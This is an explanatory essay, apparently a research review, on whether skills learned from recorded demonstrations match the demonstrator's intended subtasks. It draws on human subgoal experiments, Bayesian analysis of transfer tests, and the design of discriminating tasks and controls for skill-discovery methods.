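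If people had no preference in the puzzle, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 in the predicted direction would happen about 3% of the time. The results from the towns are stronger, but they come from maps with an obvious bottleneck, which almost any theory of subgoals predicts people will choose. They therefore can't show that people were looking for the division with the highest evidence.

### Subgoals that save planning time

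*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* starts from a different idea of what a subgoal is for. It assumes that a person chooses subgoals to cut the work of planning, and that this work depends on how the person searches. The value of heading for a subgoal z from a place s is

R(s, z) = E[ −(steps in the plan) − (time spent searching for it) ]

To reach a goal g with a set of subgoals Z, a person picks the best sequence of them, and may also head straight for g:

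V_g(s) = max over z in Z or z = g of [ R(s, z) + V_g(z) ], with V_g(g) = 0

The value of the whole set is the average over the tasks that come up, where p(s, g) is the probability of having to get from s to g:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) V_g(s)

Suppose the direct route from work to the post office takes 12 steps and 40 units of search, for a value of −52. Going via a familiar café takes 13 steps but only 8 units of search for each half, for a value of −29, so the café is a good subgoal even though it makes the walk longer.

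The researchers calculated the value of a subgoal halfway along a route for three search methods. With breadth-first search, which generated the grid demonstrations earlier, the subgoal reduces the number of cells searched. An open grid has 221 cells within ten steps of the start and only 61 within five, so two five-step searches cover 122 cells instead of 221. Iterative deepening follows one path at a time up to a depth limit, then raises the limit and starts again, which takes little memory but repeats a lot of work. With about three ways onward at each step, a ten-step search has about 59,000 paths to try, while two five-step searches have fewer than 500 in total, so the subgoal saves far more work than it does with breadth-first search.

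A random walk moves to a random neighbouring place until it reaches the target. A subgoal slows it down, because the walk must reach the subgoal first, when it might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through it. In a town of ten places that are all linked to one another, a random walk takes nine moves on average to reach a given place, and 18 to reach one and then another.

To see how far theories of subgoals differ, the researchers applied several of them to all 11,117 possible connected maps of eight places. The rivals included Solway and colleagues' best hierarchy and the theory in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) that people infer clusters of closely linked places. The researchers also applied simple rules of thumb based on degree centrality, which is the number of neighbours a place has, and betweenness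 centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths on the map pass through a place. Betweenness centrality mostly gave the same subgoals as planning by iterative deepening, and degree centrality mostly gave the same ones as planning by random walk.

For the experiment with 806 participants described in the first section, the researchers then randomly chose 30 of the 1,676 maps that suited their design. Each person made 30 longer trips, mixed with short filler trips to places they had visited less. Without the filler trips, the best subgoals would also have been the most visited places, and a person could have named them from memory alone. The table shows how much better each theory predicted people's answers than random choice did, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood.

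| Theory | "Set as a subgoal" | "Visit along the way" | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Best hierarchy (highest evidence) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Clusters of closely linked places | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
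| Degree centrality | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| QCut, which splits the map by spectral analysis | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness centrality did best on all three questions and also best predicted which of several equally short routes people had taken. The researchers suggest that people use something like it to approximate how much computation planning takes. But it is hard to calculate exactly, because that means finding the shortest path between every pair of places, and the experiment doesn't show how people manage it. The figures for the best hierarchy and the clusters are probably a little low, because both theories divide the map into regions and the researchers had to decide how to turn regions into subgoals.

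Because the instructions told participants that setting subgoals might be helpful, the results give little evidence of how often people do so unprompted. Participants who more often named a subgoal took somewhat shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29), but they may simply have been more careful.

On the whole, the experiment supports the claim that people choose subgoals that help them plan. But an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't plan in the same way. Before it has found any reward, its search is more like a random walk than iterative deepening, and the random-walk theory was among the worst at predicting people's subgoals. The comparison is loose, since an agent with a good option already knows how to reach the subgoal and a random walker doesn't. Still, a subgoal that saves a person planning time may not help an agent that has no model of its environment to plan with.

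### Divisions that come from old tasks

Both theories assume that every trip on the map is equally likely. Tomov and colleagues tested what happens when some trips are more common. In their first experiment, 87 people travelled on a subway line with ten stations in a loop, a layout with no natural clusters. Most of their practice trips ran from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, or from 10 to 7. The researchers expected this to lead people to group the stations as 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. They then asked people to go from station 6 to station 1, which takes five stops in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups, while the route through station 7 crosses two. Fifty-eight people, or two thirds, set off towards station 5.

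In the second experiment the researchers removed station 10, so that the route through station 7 was one stop shorter. After the same kind of practice, 53 of 78 people still set off the longer way, a larger share than among people who had practised random trips. People may not have learned the map well, so a later experiment kept the whole map on the screen. There, 52 of 119 people (44%) set off the longer way, compared with 43 of 178 (24%) in two groups with random practice.

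A habit of pressing certain keys doesn't explain this. Tomov and colleagues trained another 127 people on trips that never favoured either direction out of station 6, and more people still chose the direction the groups predicted (75 to 52), though the result was only just statistically reliable. The preference shifted back when the practice trips changed. People also took longer to cross a boundary between groups than to make an equally well-practised move inside one.

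These results partly support and partly weaken the inference from transfer to intended subtasks. People do adapt how they divide tasks to the tasks they meet, as the efficiency argument requires. But their divisions then suit the old tasks and can hurt their own performance on a new one. The benefits were also harder to find than the harms. Practice that should have produced helpful groups gave people no measurable advantage over random practice, whether or not they could see the map.

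Some divisions didn't reflect the tasks or help people get around the map. In another experiment, the ten places were gold mines, and neighbouring mines in each group paid the same amount. On a trip from mine 6 to mine 1, only the gold at the destination counted, yet 102 of 174 people took the direction that crossed fewer changes in pay, a slight preference at 59%. Tomov and colleagues point out that someone who cared only about planning would ignore similarities in pay.

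### Subgoals without a purpose

People might choose useful subgoals even if they don't choose them for their usefulness. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained small neural networks to produce shortest routes on the same 30 maps the 806 participants had used, and on 50 larger maps with 15 places. The networks saw routes for three quarters of the pairs of start and goal, and the researchers tested them on the rest. Their main model, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), produced a correct route for 80% of the new pairs. A version that could start by filling in the middle of a route did so for 98%.

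Many pairs of places had several equally short routes, and the training data showed each of these equally often, but the trained networks produced the route with the highest average betweenness more often than chance. The effect was small but appeared in every training run. Places with high betweenness lie on many shortest routes, so they appear in the solutions to many different problems, and this builds a general bias towards them. The bias was strongest early in training, when the networks sometimes put a central place on a route where it didn't belong. Networks trained on random routes, or on routes that visit every place once, didn't develop the bias.

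An experiment that Diuk and colleagues describe fits this account. People watched a sequence of images for 35 minutes and judged whether each one was rotated. The sequence followed a random walk on a map with three clusters. The images then continued, and people were asked to mark natural breaks. They marked more breaks where the sequence passed from one cluster to another. They had no goal to reach or route to plan, so they can't have divided the sequence there because it was useful for planning.

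These findings could support the inference. If bottlenecks stand out to anyone with enough experience of a place, useful skills will often match people's subtasks, whatever the reason. However, the networks' bias depended on training with efficient routes between many different places, so a demonstrator who has always done one job, or has done it inefficiently, may not share it.

### From maps to recorded demonstrations

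Applying the efficiency argument to a recording assumes that the demonstrator's usual tasks resemble the downstream tasks. Researchers choose the downstream tasks, and they may know little about the demonstrator's usual ones. A cook who makes the same stew every night might treat chopping the onion, carrot and celery as one subtask. That is efficient for stew, but a learner making onion soup would do better with a separate skill for chopping onions. A program that extracted exactly the cook's subtask would therefore score worse on a soup transfer test than one that learned to chop onions separately.

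For a person's division of a task to help a learner, both must also find the same things difficult. People have a small working memory but years of experience using their hands, while a robot may remember everything but struggle to grip objects, as when the robot arm had to grasp the milk carton twice. The buttons that players proposed for Pac-Man suited people who could abandon a plan when a ghost appeared, but worked less well for an agent. On the maps, even switching between two systematic search methods changed which subgoals were best.

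Finally, the demonstrator must have been free to choose the division, and often somebody else has chosen it. On Jiang and colleagues' grid, the task was a list of objects, and a shortest-path program collected them in order. The good match between LOVE's skills and the subtasks of collecting each object is therefore not evidence about whether demonstrators divide tasks efficiently. A cook following a recipe also uses someone else's division, although whoever wrote the recipe may have picked steps that recur in many dishes. In that case the efficiency argument would apply to the writer, and any match would be with the writer's subtasks.

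Some subtasks exist for safety rather than speed. For example, a surgical team counts its sponges before closing a wound. The count is an intended subtask with its own goal, and a program could easily find it because it would appear in every recording. But a "count the sponges" skill would not help a simulated surgeon learn faster if it were rewarded for closing the wound quickly, and the simulated surgeon might learn to avoid using the skill.

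Teaching also changes how people divide a task. Someone demonstrating an omelette for a beginner may stop to tilt the pan towards the camera, or separate two movements that they would normally run together. These pauses mark real boundaries in the teacher's plan for the lesson and may help the viewer, but there is no reason to expect the same boundaries to suit a robot's skills or to appear when the teacher cooks alone. Out of habit, people also keep old divisions after their tasks change, as some of the travellers in Tomov and colleagues' study did with the map in front of them.

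Even with a perfectly efficient demonstrator, other divisions may be just as useful as the intended one. In Solway and colleagues' theory, for example, the place linking the two halves of the 19-place town can belong to either half, and both divisions have the same evidence. Near-ties may be common in tasks less tidy than finding shortest trips, and the more common they are, the less a good transfer result should count as evidence that the learned skills match the intended subtasks.

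These maps are also much simpler than cooking or surgery. They had between eight and 19 places, the three-disc puzzle has 27 positions, and every move had a certain outcome, could be reversed and counted as one step. In a kitchen, some steps can't be undone, such as cracking an egg, and subtasks can overlap, as when water heats while the cook chops. To calculate the betweenness of a moment in cooking, researchers would have to decide what counts as a state and how often each dish comes up, and those decisions would determine much of the result. Even for the small maps, Solway and colleagues searched for the best hierarchy with a genetic algorithm, which can't guarantee finding it. Nobody knows the best division for a real kitchen or operating theatre, so nobody can yet check whether cooks and surgeons use it.

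## How much a transfer result says about the demonstrator's subtasks

Recordings don't contain the demonstrator's plan, so a researcher with a good transfer result can only say how probable a match is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that the result should make. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of a match after the test = odds of a match before the test × likelihood ratio

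The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the skills match the intended subtasks than if they don't. For a library that passes the test:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, given a match) / P(pass, given a mismatch)

A transfer result is strong evidence that learned skills match the demonstrator's subtasks only if mismatched skills seldom transfer. A researcher who argues only that matching skills would transfer has not shown this.

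### An easy test and a hard one

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that the skills match, which is about right for one of three equally plausible decompositions. The starting odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

| Test | Matching libraries that pass | Mismatched libraries that pass | Probability of a match after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
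| Easy | 80% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

In the easy test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 60, or 1.33, which raises the odds of a match from 0.43 to 0.57 and the probability from 0.3 to 0.36. A failure has a ratio of 20 / 40, or 0.5, so it changes the probability more than a pass does. In the hard test, a pass has a ratio of 70 / 5, or 14. A pass on the hard test is therefore much stronger evidence of a match, even though a matching library is less likely to pass it than the easy test.

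Nine easy passes in a row would raise the probability to about 0.85 only if the passes were independent, and they probably wouldn't be. A library that passes one easy test because its skills head towards objects will pass the next for the same reason, so nine similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

Selective reporting also makes a pass weaker evidence of a match. Suppose a team runs three hard suites of tasks and announces success if the library passes any of them. A matching library passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973, and a mismatched library with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143. The likelihood ratio falls from 14 to 6.8, and the probability of a match falls from 0.86 to about 0.75. If the team reports all three results and only one is a pass, the probability of a match is 0.37, because a matching library would usually have passed at least two. With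 two passes out of three, it is 0.96.

The starting probability matters as well. With 0.1 instead of 0.3, a hard pass gives 0.61 and an easy pass gives 0.13.

### How often mismatched skills pass

Researchers can estimate how often mismatched skills pass a transfer test by testing libraries they know to be mismatched. Jiang and colleagues tested four libraries with a boundary F1 below 0.4. At least one did about as well as LOVE on the three-object tasks, and none earned any reward on the hardest five-object task. These results suggest a pass rate of at least 25% on an easy test and 0% on a hard one.

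Four libraries are too few to support a figure like 5%. Even if half of all mismatched libraries could pass the hardest task, four chosen at random would all fail about 6% of the time. The four also came from only two methods.

Computer vision offers a much larger sample, though of a different kind of match. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied 491 image-recognition models. They measured how closely each model's image similarities matched over 425,000 human judgements, then tested how well the model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples each.

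The models that agreed most with people learned best, but those that agreed least did better than those in the middle, so the relationship was U-shaped. Agreement explained about 20% of the variation between models in learning from a single example. The BEiT family of models agreed very little with people and still learned new categories well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people may be sufficient but not necessary for these benefits. We therefore can't safely conclude from fast learning alone that a model groups images as people do.

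They had predicted the U shape from a simple model in which a teacher describes a new object through yes-or-no comparisons with familiar ones. If the learner disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of comparisons, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to

1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

With ε at 0.1, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as a learner in full agreement, and with ε at 0.4 it needs about 34 times as many. With ε at 0.9, the factor is 1.9 again, because a learner that is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. Skills have no obvious equivalent of reversing an answer, so this explanation may not apply to them. But with skills too, a system can score highly whether or not it matches people.

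### Libraries with the same learning curves

A mismatched library can lead to the same learning curves on the test tasks as the matching one. Every possible result is then equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. More runs estimate the curves more precisely but don't change the odds between the two libraries.

Even a perfect transfer test cannot distinguish the matching library from others with the same learning curves. Suppose that before the test, the matching library has a probability of 0.3, other libraries with the same learning curves have a combined probability of 0.15, and libraries that always fail have the remaining 0.55. After a pass, the probability of a match is 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67, and repeating the test does not change it.

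The kitchen tasks that Qiu and colleagues used contain an example. In one experiment, the agent learned from two kinds of recording:

- kettle, bottom burner, top burner, sliding cabinet
- microwave, bottom burner, top burner, hinged cabinet

One of the new tasks used the kettle, bottom burner, top burner and hinged cabinet, in that order. The top burner always follows the bottom burner, both in the recordings and in this task. A library with one skill for both burners should therefore do at least as well on this task as a library with two, so success can't show whether the demonstrator thought of the burners as one subtask or two.

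Qiu and colleagues list five as the number of subtasks for the kitchen, but these recordings contain six different manipulations. If that setting applied here, the library could not have held a separate subtask for each one. Their agent still outperformed three rival methods on the new tasks.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a learned hierarchy with a reference. Its method, HiSD, divides recordings into skills by how the scene looks, without using the recorded actions. It then builds larger skills from recurring sequences, much as byte-pair encoding does. The researchers built the reference by running the same sequence-building program on skill labels they had generated from game events, such as a change in the player's inventory.

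The recordings from Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, show a planning program making a stone pickaxe. In the version with a fixed order of steps, the reference divided all 500 recordings in the same way, with a hierarchy three levels deep. HiSD divided them in 36 different ways, with hierarchies about six levels deep on average.

The agents then learned a new task, making a wooden pickaxe, which is an early part of making a stone one. Over ten runs, the agent with HiSD's hierarchy nearly reached the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps. Its learning curve followed that of an agent with the reference hierarchy so closely that a researcher could not have told the two hierarchies apart from the curves alone.

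In the full version of Minecraft, the agent with the reference hierarchy always succeeded at collecting a log, while the agent with HiSD's hierarchy succeeded half the time. The cause of this difference is unclear. The average overlap between HiSD's skills and the labelled ones was only 38% in Minecraft, compared with 59% to 66% for the stone pickaxe recordings. HiSD may have divided the recordings in the wrong places and so learned unreliable skills, which could have made the agent fail even with a well-organised hierarchy.

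### From the library to the demonstrator

Inferring intended subtasks from transfer involves a claim about the skill library and a claim about the demonstrator. The first is that the library contains, for example, skills for fetching objects. An agent's behaviour on new tasks can test this, although inspecting the skills directly may work better.

Jiang and colleagues checked and found that LOVE's skills differed by location rather than by type of object, as did the codes that Kipf and colleagues' program learned. Each skill picked up every type about equally often. One, for example, mostly collected objects above the agent. The library therefore contained a skill for collecting something above the agent rather than one for fetching the key.

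Both kinds of skill need one choice per errand, so they reduce the search by about the same amount. Neither the boundary score nor the fast learning would have shown the difference between them. A library sorted by type might be easier to learn with, because the agent could choose a skill without checking the board, but the researchers did not test one.

Downstream tasks don't test whether the demonstrator, a person or program, also planned in terms of fetching objects, because the demonstrator takes no part in them. Inferring this from transfer requires a further premise, such as the assumption that people divide tasks in the way that best helps new learning. That assumption has only partial support.

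Qiu and colleagues start from a different premise, that subtasks are a fact about how the recordings were produced. In their account, a subgoal selects actions, so a recording contains only those that achieve it. They tested this with statistical checks, for example that the next state doesn't depend on the subgoal once the current state and action are known. The results matched their predictions on simulated driving data and on artificial sequences of colours. However, the checks take the subgoal at each step as given. They can support a general account of subgoals, but they don't show which of several possible divisions of a task guided a particular demonstrator.

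The demonstrator may also have subtasks in mind at several levels at once. Qiu and colleagues describe a trip to New York that includes walking out of the house, which includes standing up, grabbing the luggage and walking to the door. The journey may also be part of a longer business trip. A traveller could sincerely claim to intend all of these, so a skill library could match the plan at one level but not at the others.

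Harvey and colleagues note that in Minecraft's first-person view, walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone, even though the goals differ. Their demonstrator was an AI agent that wandered and repeated itself. They describe their "ground truth" as annotations based on knowledge of the game.

Keeping the two claims apart shows where more evidence would help. Suppose hard tests have made it 95% probable that a library contains fetch skills. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 60% chance that the demonstrator planned in terms of fetching. The probability of both is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. More testing could raise the 95% to 99%, but the probability of both would rise only to 0.59, so evidence about the demonstrator would help far more.

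The earlier figure of 0.86 depends on this problem being rare. A library that contains fetch skills passes the hard test 70% of the time even if the demonstrator planned differently. Mismatched libraries can average a pass rate of only 5% if such cases make up at most about 7% of them.

### Tuning for transfer

A good transfer result is also weaker evidence of a match if researchers chose the method because it transfers. Suppose a team tries ten skill lengths on the hard test and publishes the best. If all ten libraries are mismatched and each passes independently 5% of the time, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, so the probability of a match rises from 0.3 to no more than 0.52. If the team kept adjusting the method until something passed, success would be certain whether or not the skills matched, so the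 probability would stay at 0.3.

Tuning on separate tasks prevents the team from benefiting from a lucky run, but it doesn't remove the circularity. If those tasks resemble the final test, tuning keeps whichever skills are useful for that kind of task, whether or not they match the demonstrator's subtasks. Li, Zhou and Levine chose five-step action chunks partly because they performed well, so the chunks' success is no evidence that the demonstrators' subtasks lasted five steps.

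Jiang and colleagues designed LOVE to favour skills that speed up new tasks, so its good transfer mainly confirms that the design worked. However, they did not use the downstream tasks to extract the skills or choose among runs. They also found that discarding more of the rarely used skills would have sped up learning a little, yet they kept the same threshold in all their experiments.

LOVE started with ten skills, but larger numbers worked about as well. Its boundary F1 was between 0.92 and 0.96 for every number tested from 10 to 50, and it dropped to 0.86 with five skills and 0.35 with two.

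Agreement with a reference can be circular in a similar way. Qiu and colleagues assume the true number of subtasks is known, "for best performance", although they expect an upper estimate to work too. Harvey and colleagues give every method the maximum number of skills, and HiSD does best when this equals the number in their labels. Agreement with the reference is less surprising when a method has been told how many subtasks to find.

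### If usefulness or prediction is enough

If the aim is for a robot to learn new tasks quickly, a transfer test measures that directly, and an engineer has no reason to ask what the demonstrator intended as long as the robot's future tasks resemble the test tasks. But the skills that did as well as LOVE's on three objects fell far behind on five, so the engineer still needs to know what kinds of task the skills are good for.

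Harvey and colleagues suggest that learned hierarchies offer some transparency and could help people interact with AI systems. That benefit depends on whether people can understand the skills. A learning curve doesn't measure this, so the engineer can't claim the benefit from a learning curve alone.

A more philosophical reply is that an intention is just a pattern that predicts behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, on which a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. On this view, the intended subtasks are the ones that best predict what the demonstrator does, and there is no further question of whether the demonstrator "really" had them in mind.

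Even if this is right, a transfer test is the wrong measure because it scores how much reward a new learner earns, and skills can predict a demonstrator well without helping a learner. For example, the pauses in the tic-tac-toe demonstrations help predict the demonstrator but slow a learner down.

Predicting the recordings isn't enough either, because even single-step skills can reproduce them. To tell rival decompositions apart, a researcher would have to predict what the demonstrator does in new situations, such as when someone moves the key halfway through the errand.

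On this view, if two decompositions make the same predictions in every possible situation, there is no fact about which one was intended, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between them. But skill libraries can have the same learning curves on a few test tasks and still make different predictions in other situations. For example, "collect something above you" and "fetch the key" predict different behaviour when the key is below the agent.

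If a plan is a real state of the demonstrator's mind, accurate prediction is evidence of the plan, but two people could still behave alike while planning differently. Transfer experiments can't settle whether plans are real mental states in this sense.

### When the match matters in itself

In some uses, such as working out what a person wants from what they do, a mismatch does harm even if the skills are useful. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested such a method on a simulated agent that planned with options. As the method received more data on the agent's behaviour, it kept assigning a high probability to the true reward if it took the options into account, but assigned it less and less probability if it ignored them.

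For example, a commuter who treats "go to the central station" as a single routine may pass through the station even when a side street would be quicker. A method that assumes she weighs up every turn separately may infer that she likes the station, and each further trip will seem to confirm it.

Detecting mistakes is another such use. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* describes a method that infers the region where each skill should end and the normal range of measurements during it, such as force readings and distances between objects. A robot could detect errors by comparing its progress with these. If a cut between skills falls halfway through carrying a cup, the robot may treat a point in mid-air as the goal and return there after an error.

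Correcting an agent also depends on its skills matching the intended subtasks. If the agent has a "fetch the cup" skill, a supervisor who wants it to leave the cup alone can disable that skill. If its skills head for objects and stop at arbitrary points, no single skill corresponds to the instruction. If a skill collects whatever lies above the agent, a supervisor may see it pick up the cup a few times, disable it, and then find that the agent collects the cup with another skill.

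In this case, the learned skills need to match the supervisor's idea of the task, which may differ from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's subtasks matter most when the demonstrator will also correct the system, or when the purpose is to learn about the demonstrator, as in the commuter example.

How sure a supervisor needs to be depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose that relying on the skills' apparent meaning saves an hour when it is correct and wastes four hours when it is wrong. Relying on it then saves time on average only if the probability of a match is above 0.8. In the illustrative tests, one reported pass on a hard suite gives a probability of 0.86, which is enough. A pass on the easy test gives 0.36 and a report of "at least one pass" from three hard suites gives 0.75, so neither is enough.

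## Transfer tests that can separate rival decompositions

A researcher can build a test that mismatched libraries seldom pass by finding a discriminating task, a downstream task on which rival decompositions should lead to clearly different learning speeds. Jiang and colleagues found one when they lengthened the list to five objects. A researcher can also design one in advance by starting from where the decompositions differ.

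### Visiting objects without taking them

On the grid, one decomposition has a single "fetch" skill for going to an object and picking it up, and the other has a separate skill for each step. Only the second includes a skill that reaches an object and leaves it there. A transfer task can test for that skill by asking the agent to stand on three listed objects in order and ending the attempt if it picks anything up. An agent with "go to" skills already has what it needs, but using any "fetch" skill leads to failure because the skill ends with a pick-up.

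We can turn this into predictions using the earlier search estimates, again assuming that the objects are five, seven and nine moves apart, that the agent chooses at random, and that exactly one sequence of choices succeeds. One library has ten "fetch" skills, another has ten "go to" skills, and a third has ten four-step skills. Each also keeps the five primitive actions, including picking up, so the agent always has 15 actions. The table shows how many sequences the agent would have to search.

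| Library | Collect three objects | Visit three objects |
|---|---|---|
| "Fetch" skills | 3,375 | 5 × 10^24 |
| "Go to" skills | 11 million | 3,375 |
| Four-step skills | 11 million | 11 million |
| Primitive actions only | 6 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |

On the visiting task, the agent with "fetch" skills has to make all 21 moves one at a time, choosing each from a set of actions that includes ten useless skills. It should therefore learn more slowly than an agent with no skills. The figure for the four-step skills assumes that none of them includes an unwanted pick-up.

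Collecting objects, the usual transfer test, can't separate the "go to" skills from the four-step skills, because both need six choices. Visiting separates all three libraries. If the researchers write these predictions down before training, with a limit of 10 million steps, they can also say which result would count against each rival:

- "Go and pick up" is in trouble if the library learns to visit objects faster than primitive actions alone do.
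- "Go", then "pick up" is in trouble if the library does no better than primitive actions at visiting, or learns to collect as quickly as it learns to visit.
- The four-step account is in trouble if the library reliably learns either task within the limit, since random search would have only about a 4% chance on each.

Real learners don't search at random, so the exact numbers will be wrong, but the order should hold. The gaps also need to be large because learning times vary between runs. For random search, the standard deviation of the number of attempts is about as large as the average, so the mean of five runs is uncertain by about 45%. A predicted gap of several thousandfold would be detectable despite this noise, but a 1.5-fold gap would not.

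The learner also has to run each frozen skill to completion. If it can stop early, it can end "fetch the key" one step before the pick-up, turning it into "go to the key". The skills have to stay frozen because further training could remove the pick-up altogether. The rule against pick-ups has to cover unlisted objects too, or the learner could use "fetch the cup" as a quick way to cross the board.

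The same approach works for other disagreements. Jiang and colleagues' skills collected objects by location, whereas the task lists specified object types. To tell these apart, a researcher could put all six objects above the agent. An agent with a "fetch the key" skill would still need to make only one choice, but one with a "collect something above you" skill would often take the wrong object, so an agent with location-based skills should learn more slowly.

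Some environments leave little room for such differences. Li and colleagues found that, with options from Jiang and colleagues' method, learners needed about 0.02% as much practice as without them on the two-object version of the grid, 64% as much on an eight-tile sliding puzzle, and 73% as much (with a margin of error of 17 percentage points) on a small Rubik's cube. It would probably be hard to separate a good library from a mediocre one with a test on the cube.

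### Controls and what each one removes

Even on a task that can separate rival decompositions, a speed-up over primitive actions could come from any of the benefits described earlier. Controls tell these benefits apart by giving a learner some of them without the learned subtask boundaries.

| Control | What it has in common with the learned library | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length skills of the same average length | Fewer decisions, steadier exploration, faster spread of reward information | The gain came from the length of the skills |
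| The same skills with shuffled boundaries | All of that, and the same mix of long and short pieces | The position of the cuts didn't matter |
| A behaviour prior without skills | Knowledge of what demonstrators tend to do | Copying good behaviour was enough |
| Skills trained on the reference decomposition | The same training, with cuts in the reference places | The learned skills are as useful as the reference ones, though they may differ |
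| The same library under a second learner | The skills themselves | The gain doesn't depend on one algorithm |

Shuffling the learned pieces of a recording can leave many of the original cuts in place. Suppose the pieces last 6, 4 and 4 steps, with cuts after steps 6 and 10. Shuffling can give the orders 6, 4, 4 or 4, 6, 4 or 4, 4, 6. The first keeps both cuts, the second keeps one, and the third keeps neither, so half of the original cuts survive on average. Researchers can avoid this by borrowing piece lengths from other recordings, and can check the result by scoring the shuffled cuts against the original ones. They then have to train new skills on the shuffled pieces, because moving a cut changes what a skill does.

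To see how the controls divide up a gain, suppose learners need these numbers of steps to reach the same score on a new task:

| Learner | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Primitive actions only | 100 million |
| Behaviour prior without skills | 40 million |
| Fixed-length skills | 12 million |
| Shuffled boundaries | 11 million |
| Learned library | 3 million |
| Reference skills | 2.5 million |

A paper that compared the learned library only with primitive actions would report a 33-fold speed-up. Fixed-length skills already give an 8-fold speed-up, so at most a factor of 4 comes from where the cuts are placed. Results for the reference skills show that correct cuts would have added little more. If the reference skills had also needed 12 million steps, correct cuts would have been no better than arbitrary ones, and the test could not have detected a match.

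The prior and the second learner guard against both underrating and overrating a set of skills. Pertsch and colleagues' skills looked useless until the agent also had a prior. Jong and colleagues' doorway options helped, harmed or made no difference depending on how the agent explored.

### Evidence from the demonstrator

None of these controls involves the demonstrator, but at least three other kinds of test do.

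One test is to give the demonstrator the same new tasks as the learner. Someone who has practised reaching and taking an object as one unit should be slow on the first few tasks that require visiting an object without taking it, and should sometimes take the object by accident. Someone who keeps the two apart should switch easily. A second group who never practised collecting would show how hard visiting is in itself. The first few attempts matter most because people can form new subtasks quickly. Tomov and colleagues' subway experiments similarly used the direction people chose on a new trip to infer how they had grouped the stations during practice.

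Another test is to block a step partway through or complete it in advance. Suppose the rules let a person collect the objects in any order, and somebody moves the key to the far right as the person approaches it. A person who is fetching the key will probably turn and follow it, while a person who is clearing the left side first will go on to the cup. If the person starts with the key already in hand, the trip to fetch it should disappear from the recording. This test separates different goals well but levels of detail poorly, since a person who thinks "go, then pick up" would follow the key too.

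The simplest test is to ask demonstrators what the steps are, preferably before the demonstration, as Subramanian and colleagues did with their game buttons. An account given afterwards may describe the result more than the plan. Researchers could then score the learned cuts against the stated steps, and use shuffled cuts to see how much agreement chance would produce.

Each of these tests is weak alone, but for different reasons. Three independent tests that each had a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a match would have a combined ratio of 27. For a program, researchers can get stronger evidence by reading its code and rerunning it from changed starting positions.

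### How five published methods tested their skills

Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017) introduced DDO in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, and Zhu, Stone and Zhu (2022) introduced BUDS in *Bottom-Up Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*. The other three methods are Qiu and colleagues' selection-based method, Harvey and colleagues' HiSD, and LOKI, the kitchen method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2026. None of the five papers reports any of the three demonstrator tests, and the papers differ in whether they measure match and transfer on the same tasks.

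| Method | Where the researchers checked the match | Where they tested transfer or reuse | Reference skills as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | Surgical recordings | Four rooms and Atari games | No |
| BUDS | No score, only their own names for the skills | Kitchen tasks with new starting states | No |
| Selection-based method | Driving and colour sequences | New kitchen tasks | No |
| LOKI | Kitchen recordings | A new kitchen task, with no success rate | No |
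| HiSD | Craftax and Minecraft | Craftax and Minecraft | Yes |

In the Atari tests, a learning agent first played each of five games for 1,000 episodes. Fox and colleagues recorded 100 runs by this agent, extracted options from them, and restarted the agent with the options for another 4,000 episodes. They compared this agent with one that played 5,000 episodes using only primitive actions. The options sped up learning considerably in four of the five games.

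The demonstrator was a partly trained agent with no stated subtasks, and the task presented as new was the game it had already been playing. The researchers also chose the number of options based on how well the agent performed with them. The comparison didn't include fixed-length skills, a behaviour prior or a second learner.

Fox and colleagues' explanation for the gain doesn't depend on subtasks. Their agents sometimes act at random to explore, but a running option blocks these random actions until it ends. In their four-room experiment, the agent explored 20% of the time. With primitive actions, it has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of taking ten steps without exploring. With a ten-step option, it makes only one choice, so the chance is 80%. Any useful ten-step option would bring this benefit.

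The surgical recordings show eight surgeons using a robot to practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing, and experts labelled each moment. Fox and colleagues counted a learned cut as correct if exactly one expert mark fell within a 300-millisecond window around it. They found that 72% of the cuts were correct, compared with 14% for random guessing. This is good evidence that DDO found real structure. But the measure resembles precision and doesn't penalise missed boundaries, so a program that made one correct cut in each recording would score 100%.

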